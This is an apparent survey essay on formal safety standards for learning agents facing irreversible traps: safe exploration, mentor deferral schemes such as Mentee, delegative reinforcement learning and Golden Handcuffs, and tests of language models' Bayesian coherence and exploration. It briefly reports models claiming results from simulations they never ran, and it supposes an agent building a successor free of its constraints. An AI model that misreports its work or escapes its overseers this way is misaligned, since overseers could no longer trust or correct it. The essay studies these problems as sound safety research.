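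Requiring the agent to be Bayes-optimal doesn't reliably prevent this either. In a second example, the observations spell out a message in Morse code with a false promise of long-lasting reward if the agent first keeps taking the bad action for a while. When the reward doesn't come, a new message follows with an apology and another promise. With a suitable prior, the agent keeps obeying for a substantial part of its effective lifetime. This can happen even though the agent's class of environments contains no traps, because the actual environment isn't in that class.

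Although the example needs a contrived prior, it shows that the guarantee is useful only if the assumption about the world is true or nearly true, just as Taylor's agent needs a good prior. The assumption may be easier to check than a prior, because people can test whether physical laws are local but can't test the weight of every possible program. This seems to be the best argument for Kosoy's approach, though the approach makes the standard objective only relative to the assumption.

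### The cost of computing the Bayesian answer

Taylor's proposal has a computational difficulty that the theory of ideal agents obscures. When there are traps, even approximating the Bayes-optimal policy is NP-hard. An efficient way to do so would also efficiently solve a huge family of problems that have no known efficient method, and that have none at all unless P = NP.

To illustrate the difficulty, suppose an agent must set each of 50 switches up or down, once and in order. It considers 200 hypotheses equally likely. Each hypothesis specifies positions for three switches, such as "3 up, 17 down, 40 up", and predicts that heaven will open as soon as the agent sets any one of the three as specified. If heaven hasn't opened after the last switch, the agent goes to hell.

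Each hypothesis is easy to satisfy by itself, but because of the trap the agent gets only one attempt. A patient Bayes-optimal agent must therefore find the settings that satisfy as many of the 200 hypotheses as possible. There are 2⁵⁰ combinations of settings, about 10¹⁵, and finding the best one is a standard NP-hard problem. If the agent could start again after a failure, it could satisfy one hypothesis per round and would reach heaven within 200 rounds.

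To find out whether one combination satisfies all 200 hypotheses, the agent would have to know the best expected value to within 1/200. This matches Kosoy's report that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee an error below some fixed multiple of 1/N for N hypotheses, even if every hypothesis is deterministic. Thompson sampling approaches Bayes optimality in a reasonable time when there are no traps, at least for a short list of small environments, but it is more or less certain to enter any trap eventually.

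This weakens Taylor's suggestion as advice for building real agents. In general, no practical agent can maximize expected utility under a good prior, so we still need to know which approximations are good enough. Bayes optimality is unaffected as a standard for ideal agents, because they have unlimited computing power by definition.

### Exploring only where it is safe

Some environments with traps are learnable, because an agent can study them safely until it knows where the traps are. Checking whether a given prior allows this is itself NP-hard. Kosoy therefore proposed a restricted method called the expanding safety envelope. For each hypothesis, the designers list the actions that are safe in each state, meaning that they lose no long-term value. The list must include at least one optimal action for every state. The agent then proceeds in rounds:

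1. It takes random actions, but only ones that every remaining hypothesis lists as safe.
2. It observes where they lead and discards the hypotheses that predicted something else.
3. With fewer hypotheses left, more actions may be safe under all of them, so it returns to step 1 with a larger set.

Suppose a household robot knows that one of two doors leads to the kitchen and the other to the cellar stairs. It also knows that the cellar's light switch is next to the cellar door. Driving around the hall is safe under both hypotheses. If the robot finds the switch by the left door, it can safely open the right one.

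This is a formal version of Rohin Shah's suggestion that an agent should explore only when it is confident that doing so will cause no permanent harm. Kosoy describes the principle as optimism about uncertainty that can be resolved with little loss and pessimism about uncertainty that can be resolved only with great loss. The method is computationally manageable, unlike exact Bayesian planning. One can also work out in advance whether the agent will get stuck.

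At the panel, the method gets stuck immediately because no action is safe under both X and Y. Button A is safe only under X, and button B only under Y. The method doesn't solve Kosoy's original problem, but it distinguishes the worlds where caution is enough from those where an agent has to take a risk.

Under a rich prior such as a universal prior, some hypothesis always predicts that the next action leads to hell, however harmless that action has been so far. If the agent avoids every action that is dangerous under some hypothesis, it can do nothing. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* accepts that an agent with a rich prior can discover safe actions only approximately. The agent would have to ignore sufficiently improbable dangers, and which dangers those are would again depend on the prior. The proposed guarantee is also weaker than ordinary optimality, because it compares the agent only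 with policies that stay within the safe actions the agent can discover. Someone also has to supply the first safe actions, either by listing them in advance or by acting as an advisor to whom the agent can delegate.

### The programme in 2025 and 2026

Kosoy's programme has not yet solved the problem of traps. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, a funding proposal for the research group CORAL, Kosoy expects progress from studying "metacognitive agents". Besides acting in the world, such an agent can run programs and observe their output. Running a program rarely does lasting harm, so the agent can learn about computations by trial and error even when its environment is too dangerous to explore that way. It can then use what it has learned to approximate the Bayes-optimal plan.

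Kosoy has sketched how this might work. The agent looks for simple patterns in its own beliefs, such as a rule that separates safe actions from dangerous ones. Whenever its beliefs contain a useful pattern, the agent should find and exploit it. This could help with the switches, where the difficulty is computational, but not at the panel, where no amount of computation reveals the right button.

The group's main published results from 2025 concern a different problem, in which none of the agent's hypotheses describes the world completely. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2025) studies slot machines whose behaviour is only partly predictable, and treats the unpredictable part as an opponent's move. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extends this approach and improves the best known regret bounds in two settings, but does not consider how much computation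 the agent needs. Such results could eventually help with the false Morse messages, but they don't show how an agent should handle irreversible mistakes.

The effort is small. When Kosoy wrote the funding proposal, the team was Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who wanted to hire a third researcher. Kosoy explains in *Gauging interest for a learning theoretic agenda mentorship* that a mentorship programme planned in 2025 did not take place that year for lack of money. In mid-2026, ALTER (2026), an Israeli organisation that provides administrative support, reported that the group was still making progress and had funding until about the end of 2027.

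## Standards that rely on a trusted mentor

An agent that faces two unmarked buttons, one leading to heaven and the other to hell, can't find the right one by thinking or by safe experiment, but it may be able to ask someone who knows. Trainee surgeons similarly learn by watching an experienced surgeon and gradually taking over, instead of by trial and error.

A mentor is a trusted policy, human or artificial, to which the agent can hand over the choice of action. Several researchers have proposed standards in which the mentor replaces the best possible policy as the benchmark. If π_m is the mentor's policy, the agent's policy π must satisfy, in the true environment μ,

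lim inf [V(π, μ | hₜ) − V(π_m, μ | hₜ)] ≥ 0 as t → ∞, with probability 1.

Under this standard, the agent may end up doing better than the mentor would from the same position, but not noticeably worse. Like asymptotic optimality, it is defined without a prior. An agent could meet the standard by deferring to the mentor forever, so researchers also require it to ask for help less and less often.

The comparison starts from wherever the agent has ended up. If the agent has already ruined itself, the mentor couldn't do any better from there, so the agent passes. Mentor-relative regret is stricter because it compares two separate lives with the same beginning:

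R = E[r₁ + … + r_T | π_m, μ] − E[r₁ + … + r_T | π, μ]

If the mentor would have gone to heaven and the agent went to hell, this regret grows by 1 at every step.

### Mentee

Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee after proving that asymptotically optimal agents end up destroyed or incapacitated in dangerous environments. When Mentee isn't deferring to its mentor, it maximizes expected reward under its posterior, as AIXI does. It has a prior over environments and another over the policies the mentor might be following. It learns about the mentor's policy only from the actions the mentor takes on its behalf.

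Mentee defers when it expects to learn something. For each number of steps m, it calculates how much information it would gain if the mentor acted for the next m steps. Write I(m, k) for the result of this calculation k steps ago. The probability of deferring is then

β = Σ 1/(m²(m + 1)) · min{1, (η/m) · I(m, k)}, summed over all m ≥ 1 and all k from 0 to m − 1,

where η is a constant that makes Mentee more or less eager to defer. The fractions add up to 1, so β is never more than 1. The sum includes earlier calculations because some lessons take several steps. If ten steps with the mentor looked informative a moment ago, that result keeps β up until the ten steps are over, which makes it less likely that the lesson will break off halfway.

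Cohen and colleagues prove that Mentee eventually does at least as well as its mentor. Their proof relies on Mentee's priors having finite entropy, which means it has only a finite amount of information to gain. If β kept returning to some fixed positive level, Mentee would expect to gain an infinite amount, so β must go to zero with probability 1. By then, Mentee can accurately predict what will happen under its own policy and what would happen if the mentor took over. If its own policy were worth less, Mentee would notice and change it.

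The proof assumes that both priors assign the truth some weight and that the effective horizon is bounded, as it is under geometric discounting. It doesn't assume that the mentor is good at the task. The theorem doesn't make Mentee safe overall, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, because Mentee can still misjudge a situation when it acts on its own. A household robot that has only seen its mentor cross flat floors might wrongly predict that stairs are a useful shortcut. If it fell and got stuck in the cellar, it would still meet the standard, because the mentor would do no better from that position.

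Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee in the same trap-filled mazes as Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling. The reward dispensers were at least five moves from the start. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Mentee assumed that the mentor's possible moves on each tile could be any non-empty set of the four directions, which gives 15¹⁰⁰ candidate policies for a maze of 100 tiles. Mentee always deferred to the mentor when it had at least 10 bits of information to gain.

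Over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward on average than those three agents and its mentor. It deferred on 6.7 percent of steps (±2.5 percentage points). Mentee could beat its mentor because the mentor, a random walker, left a dispenser as soon as it found it, whereas Mentee could return and stay there. The other agents were at a disadvantage because only Mentee had access to someone who knew where the traps were. The test shows that an agent can use such help well with few requests.

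### Delegative reinforcement learning

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, proved a stronger guarantee for a much simpler class of environments. The agent has a finite list of N hypotheses. Each one describes both a Markov decision process with finitely many states and how the mentor, whom Kosoy calls the advisor, behaves in it. The advisor must be "ε-sane", which means that in every state

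- it never takes an action that loses long-term value, and
- it takes an action that is optimal in the long term with a probability above ε.

This allows quite a poor advisor. With ε = 0.02, for example, it might dither in the hall 97 percent of the time, as long as it never drives the robot down the cellar stairs. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* explains that an earlier version of the theory needed an advisor whose most probable action was always optimal.

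The agent uses a cautious form of Thompson sampling:

1. It draws a hypothesis from its posterior and follows the optimal policy for that hypothesis for a fixed number of steps.
2. Before each action, it checks whether every remaining hypothesis gives the advisor some chance of taking that action in the present state. If so, the action counts as safe and the agent takes it.
3. Otherwise it delegates, and learns from what the advisor does.
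4. It permanently discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a small threshold.

When the agent faces the two buttons, neither passes the check, so it delegates to the advisor, who presses the right one. Without the last rule, a hypothesis with a tiny probability could keep the agent from taking a useful action. The rule introduces a small risk that the agent will discard the true hypothesis.

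As γ approaches 1, the agent's regret shrinks in proportion to (1 − γ)^(1/4), and the number of delegations grows in proportion to (1 − γ)^(−1/4). If γ rises from 0.9999 to 0.99999999, the effective horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, but the agent needs only about ten times as many delegations. As with Mentee, the proof relies on the fact that there is a limited amount of information to learn, and each delegation is expected to reveal at least a certain amount about which hypothesis is true.

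Unlike Mentee, this agent learns to do as well as the optimal policy, even if the advisor rarely acts optimally. It learns from the advisor which actions are safe, and from the rewards which of these are good.

However, the bound on regret also contains a factor of N^(3/2), which is 1,000 for 100 hypotheses. Even counting only that factor, the bound gives no useful guarantee unless 1 − γ is below 10⁻¹². The agent must also adjust its settings to γ in advance.

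### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

With finitely many states, an agent could in principle ask about each one. But a robot in a real house never sees exactly the same scene twice, so it has to judge whether an old answer applies to a new situation.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied this problem for an agent whose only aim is to avoid catastrophe. They required the agent's total risk beyond the mentor's to go to zero as the number of steps T grows. A low average risk is not enough, because an agent with a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe per step has a 63 percent chance of at least one catastrophe in 1,000 steps.

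In general, an agent that asks its mentor for help on a vanishing share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor could avoid it with certainty. Two assumptions make the problem solvable.

The assumption about similarity is "local generalization". Describe each situation s by n numbers, and write μ(s, a) for the chance of avoiding catastrophe when taking action a in s. For any two situations s and s′, and some constant L,

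|μ(s, π_m(s)) − μ(s, π_m(s′))| ≤ L · (distance between s and s′).

So an action the mentor took in a similar situation is almost as safe as the one the mentor would take in the current one. For example, a 3 mm spot on an X-ray and a 3.1 mm spot usually call for the same treatment. If the risk jumps at exactly 3 mm, the description has to place the two cases far apart.

The mentor's policy is assumed to belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn. The class is simple enough if a good learner would make only a limited number of wrong predictions, even when an adversary chooses the situations. A weaker condition on the class is enough if the situations don't concentrate too heavily on a few points.

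*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut and colleagues) extends the result to an agent that also has to collect reward in a world where its actions have permanent effects. The agent predicts what the mentor would do and checks these predictions by asking the mentor at random moments. It then looks for an earlier situation, within a small distance d of the present one, in which it saw the mentor take the predicted action. If it finds one, it takes that action; otherwise it asks the mentor for help.

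This rule limits the risk from each wrong prediction. If the agent takes the wrong action in a familiar situation, the mentor took the same action in a situation at most d away, so the extra risk is at most L · d. Suppose n = 1, L = 1 and T is a million. Apart from constant and logarithmic factors, the algorithm sets d to 0.001 and makes about 32 wrong predictions, so the total extra risk is about 3 percent. The agent can lose at most the reward of all million steps in a catastrophe, so the regret is roughly 32,000, or about 3 percent of the total.

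In general, regret and the number of requests both grow no faster than about T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Both therefore become negligible as a share of T, but very slowly if a situation takes many numbers to describe:

| Numbers needed to describe a situation (n) | Growth of regret and requests | Share of the first million steps | Steps until the share falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T^(3/4) | 3% | 10⁸ |
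| 2 | T^(5/6) | 10% | 10¹² |
| 5 | T^(11/12) | 32% | 10²⁴ |
| 10 | T^(21/22) | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |

These figures also leave out constant and logarithmic factors. A camera image consists of thousands of numbers, so for most robots the theorem shows what is possible but does not provide a usable method. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest giving the agent recorded examples at the start. The theorem also requires the agent to measure similarity perfectly, but detecting unfamiliar inputs reliably is still an open problem.

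The result is valuable because it needs no prior over environments. It also compares the agent's life with the separate life its mentor would have led, so an agent that falls into a trap the mentor would have avoided gets no credit for behaving well inside it. But the agent learns only from the mentor's answers, not from rewards, so unlike Kosoy's agent, it has no guarantee of approaching the optimum when the mentor is mediocre.

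### Pessimism about the unfamiliar

Mentee can still walk into a trap when it acts on its own. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, addressed this by replacing the Bayesian average with a worst case. Their agent collects environments, starting with the most probable, until their combined posterior probability reaches a chosen threshold, such as 95 percent. It then picks the policy with the highest worst-case value across these environments.

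Suppose three environments have probabilities of 0.80, 0.16 and 0.04. A familiar action is worth 0.7 in all of them, and a new one is worth 0.9 in the most probable environment and 0.1 in the other two. The new action is worth 0.74 on average, so a Bayes-optimal agent takes it. The pessimistic agent considers the two most probable environments, finds that the new action is worth only 0.1 in one of them, and takes the familiar action.

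A pessimistic agent hardly explores, so it relies on its mentor to explore. It draws an environment and a mentor policy from its posterior. The more this mentor would gain in that environment, compared with the agent's worst-case estimate of what it would gain itself, the more likely the agent is to defer. Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the chance of deferring goes to zero. They also proved that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with a probability as close to 1 as its designers choose, never be the first to cause an event from a given class. The designers don't have to know in advance which events in the class are bad.

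### The Golden Handcuffs agent

Ebtekar and Cohen get a similar effect from a Bayesian average by changing the range of rewards that the agent considers possible. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's universal prior also covers environments with rewards as low as −L, where L is a large number. After a while, the agent confidently expects ordinary rewards as long as it does familiar things, and it believes it could lose a great deal by doing anything else. This explains the name "Golden Handcuffs".

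Suppose L = 999 and the agent's present life has value 0.8. A new scheme would bring a reward of 1 at every step, unless it leads to a reward of −999 forever, which the agent thinks will happen with probability q. The scheme has expected value 1 − 1,000q, so the agent adopts it only if q is below 1 in 5,000. If the worst possible reward were 0, as it is for AIXI, the agent would accept any risk below 1 in 5.

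The agent usually takes the Bayes-optimal action, but it yields to a mentor in two cases:

- *For safety.* If the best value it can expect is −1 or less, a mentor chooses the action at that step. With L = 999, this happens at the latest when the agent gives a probability of 1 in 500 to a reward of −L forever, whatever it does.
- *For exploration.* At step t, it starts a period of exploration with probability t^(−1/3). A mentor, drawn at random if there are several, then acts for about ln t/(6(1 − γ)) steps. With γ = 0.9, the probability at step 1,000,000 is 1 percent and the period is 23 steps.

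Both kinds of help become rare. With γ = 0.9, exploration takes up at most 35 percent of the first million steps and 5 percent of the first billion. The expected number of safety interventions over the agent's whole life is at most

L/(1 − γ) · ln(1/w(μ)),

where w(μ) is the prior weight of the true environment. With L = 999 and a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, that is about 690,000 steps. Each time the agent takes a negative reward seriously and doesn't receive one, the environments that predicted it lose weight, and this can't go on forever.

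### Performance compared with the best mentor

Ebtekar and Cohen's first main theorem, which concerns reward, bounds how often the agent does worse than its best mentor. For any small ε, the expected number of steps among the first T at which the agent's value is at least ε below the best mentor's grows more slowly than T^(2/3+ε). The best mentor may differ from step to step. This is what they mean by regret of order T^(2/3+ε), and it improves on Cohen and Hutter's result, which involved a single mentor and gave no rate.

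The theorem holds in every environment in the agent's class whose rewards are never negative. The prior affects how long the agent takes to succeed, but not whether it does. A bad prior can stop a Bayes-optimal agent from learning anything. This agent acts Bayes-optimally at nearly every step, but the few steps its mentors take can correct a bad prior. If a mentor departs from a dogmatic policy during a period of exploration, the next ordinary reward refutes the dogma, just as it does after one of AIQI's random actions. If no mentor ever departs from the policy, the dogma may persist, but then the mentors gain no advantage over the agent by departing from it.

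The theorem compares the agent with its mentors from the agent's current position, so an agent stuck in hell would also satisfy it. The theorem therefore needs a separate theorem about safety.

### Why a mentor goes first

The second main theorem says that the agent, when acting on its own, is never the first to bring about a simple unprecedented event. An event here is a condition E that a program can check from the history and the action that the agent is about to take, such as "the robot drives onto the stairs". Let K(E) be the length in bits of the shortest such program. For some constant C, the theorem holds whenever

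L ≥ 2^(K(E)+C).

The proof uses the same trick as the dogmatic prior:

1. Consider an environment that behaves just like the agent's mixture until E happens for the first time, and then pays −L forever.
2. A short program for E yields a short program for this environment, so its weight is at least about 2^(−K(E)).
3. Until E happens, the history provides no evidence against this environment, so its weight doesn't fall.
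4. If L is large enough, this weight is enough to bring the expected value after E down to −1 or less.
5. The agent acts on its own only when it can expect more than −1, and it picks the best action available. It therefore never picks the one that brings about E.

In the dogmatic prior, this kind of environment keeps an agent following one arbitrary policy. Here the agent suspects that every simple novelty might lead to something terrible, and the mentors decide which novelties to try. The agent's suspicion about driving onto the stairs begins to weaken once a mentor has done it and nothing terrible has happened.

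It weakens gradually. If L is 1,000 times the required minimum, mentors must bring about E at least 36 times before the agent can do so on its own. The same calculation applies to the trivial event "another step has passed", so the agent leaves its earliest steps to its mentors. If L = 1,000,000, mentors control roughly the first 6,300 steps, up to an unknown constant factor.

The guarantee is weaker for harm that shows up only after a delay. Suppose the agent leaves a tap running and the building floods an hour later. If a simple program can recognise the flood in the agent's observations, a mentor takes over as soon as the flood appears. The agent also avoids actions that it expects to cause a flood, but the theorem doesn't ensure that it will foresee one.

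### The mentor's ceiling

Mentee, the pessimistic agent and Golden Handcuffs are guaranteed only to match their mentors. They may do better by combining familiar steps more sensibly, as Mentee did in the maze. Golden Handcuffs can't do better in ways that are both new and simple to recognise, because it doesn't distinguish good novelties from bad ones. For example, suppose E is "the robot has just finished the whole house in under an hour" and no mentor has ever managed this. The theorem which implies that the robot will stay off the stairs also implies that it won't finish the house that fast.

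Changing L doesn't resolve this. A smaller L gives the agent more freedom to achieve new things, but also to cause new accidents of the same complexity. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest using more capable or adventurous mentors, if someone can formally verify that they are safe. Kosoy's agent doesn't have this limit, but only because its advisor already takes the optimal action occasionally.

### Mentors who err

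None of these agents needs a mentor who can recognise every danger. Cohen and Hutter consider this an advantage over schemes in which a supervisor watches and intervenes. Some harmful plans are so complicated that a human supervisor wouldn't see the danger in them, but a human would also never carry out a plan that complicated.

The mentor's own actions have to be safe, and some of the guarantees can fail if it makes even rare mistakes. Kosoy's agent treats an action as safe if every remaining hypothesis gives the advisor a nonzero chance of taking it. If the advisor drives onto the cellar stairs by mistake once in a billion steps, and the hypotheses reflect this, the agent may drive onto them whenever that looks useful. The theorem assumes that the advisor never makes such a mistake. Plaut and colleagues' result allows for a fallible mentor, but then it guarantees only that the agent's risk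 of catastrophe is about the same as the mentor's. With Golden Handcuffs, a single accident by a mentor can remove the protection against that kind of accident, unless L is well above the minimum.

Even a careful mentor can be unsafe when it takes over partway through, just as a pilot who would never fly into a storm may have to take the controls inside one. Ebtekar and Cohen note that each mentor inherits the consequences of what others have done, and that more research is needed on whether mentors can stay safe under these conditions. They also point out that the agent might build a successor without the same constraints, and that a mentor who overrides the original agent may be unable to stop the successor.

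A mentor may not exist, or may not be available for a third of the first million steps. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) considers an agent that can abstain from acting instead of asking for help. The agent starts with a policy that works well in familiar situations, and it is cautious elsewhere. It can achieve sublinear regret if situations are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. But if every situation is very unfamiliar, there is no safe way to explore and sublinear regret is impossible. Abstaining helps only where doing nothing is safe, so it doesn't help if the agent goes to hell for failing to press a button in time.

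### The choice of prior and of L

For Golden Handcuffs, the prior matters much more for safety than for eventual performance. The theorem about unprecedented events protects against an event E only if L is at least 2^(K(E)+C), and K(E) depends on the programming language. In a sufficiently strange language, "the robot drives onto the stairs" might take a million bits to express, so L would have to be astronomically large. C also depends on the language, and nobody has calculated it for a realistic one.

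Even an ordinary programming language may need a long program to recognise an injured pedestrian in camera images. The designers don't need such a program if a simpler unprecedented event, such as the robot leaving the building, has to happen first. If the mentors are themselves short programs, which human mentors are not, E can even be "an action that no mentor would ever take here", which covers everything at once.

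Making L very large for safety weakens the bound on the agent's shortfall, because some of the bound's terms grow with the square of L. With a single mentor, γ = 0.9, L = 999 and a prior weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ for the true environment, the bound is uninformative until about step 10²⁵. The agent may learn far faster than the bound guarantees, but only experiments could show this, and nobody can run the agent as defined because its prior is not computable. Cohen and Hutter showed how to use a computable class of environments and still protect against events that a program can recognise quickly, but the resulting algorithm is extremely slow. Ebtekar and Cohen hope that neural networks can approximate the agent, and they expect to need experiments to find out whether any value of L makes it both safe enough and useful enough for real tasks.

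## What the two standards can say about advanced AI

Nobody can run AIXI, Inq or the Golden Handcuffs agent as defined, so their relevance to real AI systems lies in the standards behind them. We might use such a standard to measure a system's capability, predict its behavior, or decide whether to trust it. A standard that is useful for one of these purposes may be useless for another.

### Measuring capability

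Genewein and colleagues use the Legg-Hutter score to place AI systems on a single scale whose upper end is AIXI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly as capable as the median person at most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) outperforms large groups of experts at virtually everything people do. As an example, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably do better than this group in perhaps a tenth of the time.

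They don't use the score literally, and couldn't, because no program can compute it. Its continuous scale lets them discuss the route from AGI to ASI without fixing exact thresholds.

Leike and Hutter proved that the score depends on the prior, but this affects some comparisons much more than others. Suppose system A scores 0.9 on software tasks and 0.3 in unfamiliar physical surroundings, while system B scores 0.6 on both. A ranks first if software has more than half of the total weight, and B ranks first if it has less. A system that scores 0.95 on both beats A and B whatever the weights are. An ASI in the sense above would outscore a person on almost every task, so it will rank higher under any prior that puts most of its weight on tasks people care about. The order of two current models with uneven abilities depends much more on the choice of prior.

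Genewein and colleagues accept that the choice of universal machine may matter in practice. To address this, they suggest collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training a general predictor on it. The dataset would then play the role of the programming language, and someone would still have to choose the dataset.

Asymptotic optimality can't rank systems at all, because an agent either meets the standard or doesn't, and no finite test can show which.

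### The prior in a trained network

Even if we know that a system maximizes expected value, we can predict little about its behavior until we know its prior. AIXI's designers write its prior down. Nobody writes down a prior for a neural network, but training can give the network something that works like a prior.

Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, tested this on small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. They trained one network on sequences of tosses from coins with a bias of either 0.2 or 0.8, and another on sequences from coins with any bias from 0 to 1. They then gave both networks new sequences from coins with a bias of 0.2 or 0.8.

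An ideal predictor with the first prior only has to find out which of two coins it has, so it loses about 1 bit over a sequence of this length. (Losing 1 bit means giving the sequence half the probability that someone who knew the coin would have given it.) With the second prior, it has to estimate the coin's bias, and it loses about 3.3 bits. Over 256 predictions, the exact Bayesian predictor lost 2.290 fewer bits with the first prior than with the second, and the transformer lost 2.293 fewer.

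The Bayesian account also predicted how a network would fail. In another experiment, each of 64 symbols stood for a pair of values that changed independently of each other. Feder and Urbanke shuffled the symbols in the test sequences without retraining the network. A Bayesian predictor limited to the sources in the training data can never represent the shuffled source, however much data it gets. They calculated that its loss would settle at about 2.24 bits per symbol in one version of the test. After 1,024 symbols, the loss was 2.30 bits per symbol for the Bayesian predictor and 2.31 for the transformer.

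For these networks, "Bayes-optimal under the training distribution" is a precise prediction that could have turned out false. How well it holds also depends on the network's size and training. When the pairing changed with every sequence, so that the network had to discover it each time, two-layer networks did slightly worse than a Bayesian predictor that ignored the pairing. Eight-layer networks with more training came close to the full Bayesian predictor, with 0.040 bits compared to the predictor's 0.038. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) reports a similarly small gap on other synthetic problems.

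These results concern prediction, but a Bayes-optimal agent must also plan. Genewein and colleagues note that adding explicit planning to a sufficiently general predictor would follow AIXI's design. They consider it an open question how closely today's agents follow that design.

### Does a language model have one prior?

Nobody can write down the exact Bayesian predictor for a large part of the internet, so researchers check whether the probabilities a general-purpose language model gives are consistent with one another.

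Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked models about logically related future events. For example, a film can't be more likely to get a rating of at least 95 percent than one of at least 90 percent, and anyone who assigns probabilities that violate this will accept bets that are certain to lose money. When the questions were asked in separate conversations, the answers allowed such bets in more than half of the scenarios for almost every model and rule. Within a single conversation, the rate fell to 10 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. So a model may have something like a coherent prior within one conversation, but it does not have one across conversations.

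They also tested updating by asking models to identify which of eight candidate classes an invented protein belonged to. Each model chose among six experiments, and its prompt gave the prior and all the relevant probabilities. Without step-by-step reasoning, every model's final probability for the correct class was more than 30 percentage points below that of an exact Bayesian agent. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B matched the exact agent. In a harder version that had no exact formula, reasoning alone wasn't enough, and models reported results from simulations they had never run. Once Gemini 2.5 Pro could execute code, it wrote a real simulation and matched the Bayesian agent.

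This fits the finding in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) that larger and more capable models update more consistently with Bayes' theorem. But a model that can apply a prior it is given may use quite a different one when it is given none.

One test seems not to depend on which prior a model has. Someone who is 60 percent sure that a drug works, and expects tomorrow's data to raise this to 70 percent on average, should be 70 percent sure already. A Bayesian therefore can't expect their next update to raise or lower their estimate on average. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to five models that chose laboratory experiments over ten rounds, with results taken from seven published datasets. All five overreacted to new data, even after a correction for measurement noise,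 which can make a perfect Bayesian seem to overreact.

However, the test relies on the agent's own expectation, so a Bayesian with an overconfident prior will also keep making large corrections when the world surprises it. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) avoids this problem by having the model generate the new data itself. It also cites controlled experiments from 2024 in which language models failed this kind of test.

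### How language-model agents explore

Asymptotic optimality demands far more exploration than Bayes optimality, but current language-model agents mostly explore too little for either.

*Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) gave three models a choice among options that always paid 75, 50 and 25, so one try of each was enough to find the best. Only the options' names changed. They were random strings, the correct labels "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest", or the same labels with "Highest" and "Lowest" swapped. The table gives regret as a share of the worst possible regret. UCB1 is a standard bandit algorithm that favours options it has rarely tried and ignores their names.

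| Agent | Random names | Correct names | Swapped names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| UCB1 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

There were only ten runs per condition, but the names had a very large effect on the first two models. This doesn't necessarily show that the models are irrational. An agent that is sure "Highest" means highest has no reason to try anything else, so its behaviour is Bayes-optimal under a prior that trusts names. Austin and colleagues also found that models explored much more when all rewards were negative, although this doesn't change which option is best. A suitable prior can explain that too, for example a belief that good options normally pay something positive. If we can choose the prior after seeing the behaviour, Bayes optimality can explain all of these results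 without predicting any of them.

The biochemical experiments are evidence that some of the failure does not come from a prior. The models mentioned exploration in 92 percent of their reasoning traces, but they kept choosing candidates close to those they had already tried, and telling them explicitly to explore made no difference. Akke and colleagues then removed the list of past results from the prompt of models that had a statistical tool, so the data reached them only through the tool. These models sought out uncertain candidates about as much as Thompson sampling does. A Bayes-optimal agent's choices would depend on the content of the data and hardly at all on where the data appear. Akke and colleagues reasonably conclude that the models are inclined to explore but are bad at it.

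In other experiments, agents settled on an option too early. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents delegated work to one of two partners over 50 rounds. They typically committed to one partner within the first few rounds, and often to the worse one. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) reports that making the output more random doesn't fix this, because the underlying strategy stays the same. Training for success at tasks can make exploration worse. In *Look Before You Leap* (2026), such training reduced the share of discoverable features found by Qwen3-4B, a small model, from 28.5 to 18.8 percent. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) reports that models trained on bandits improved mainly by exploiting in more sophisticated ways.

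Much stronger models still have difficulty. In *EmbodiedLab* (2026), where agents must experiment to find things out, Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 41.4 percent of 35 tasks and GPT-6 Astra on 35.7 percent. On the tasks where agents had to decide what to try and when to stop, Opus succeeded on 30 percent and Astra on 10 percent. *RoboQuest* (2026) traces 43 to 46 percent of three frontier models' failures to evidence they never gathered, although they could carry out the physical actions reliably when given the missing information.

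The theorem that asymptotically optimal agents must try everything therefore describes a danger that current agents hardly pose. It could become relevant if developers tried to fix agents' lack of exploration by making them explore indefinitely.

### Safety that arrives in the limit

In *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*, Michael Cohen asks whether designers can hope to prove that an agent is safe for its entire life. Cohen had proved, under certain assumptions, that one agent eventually becomes "benign" with probability 1, and wanted a stronger result.

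Suppose an agent correctly learns what people value from what it observes. Because it can learn almost any values, some sequence of observations would convince it that everyone would be better off dead. Cosmic rays occasionally flip bits in a computer's memory, and there is a tiny but positive probability that the flips will produce exactly that sequence. So the agent can't be safe for its whole life with probability 1. It can presumably still be safe in the limit, because the share of flipped bits settles at a very small value that a competent learner can allow for.

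Cohen is willing to accept the risk from cosmic rays. The example shows that no physical machine can be safe for its whole lifetime with probability 1, so designers need to decide what else to aim for.

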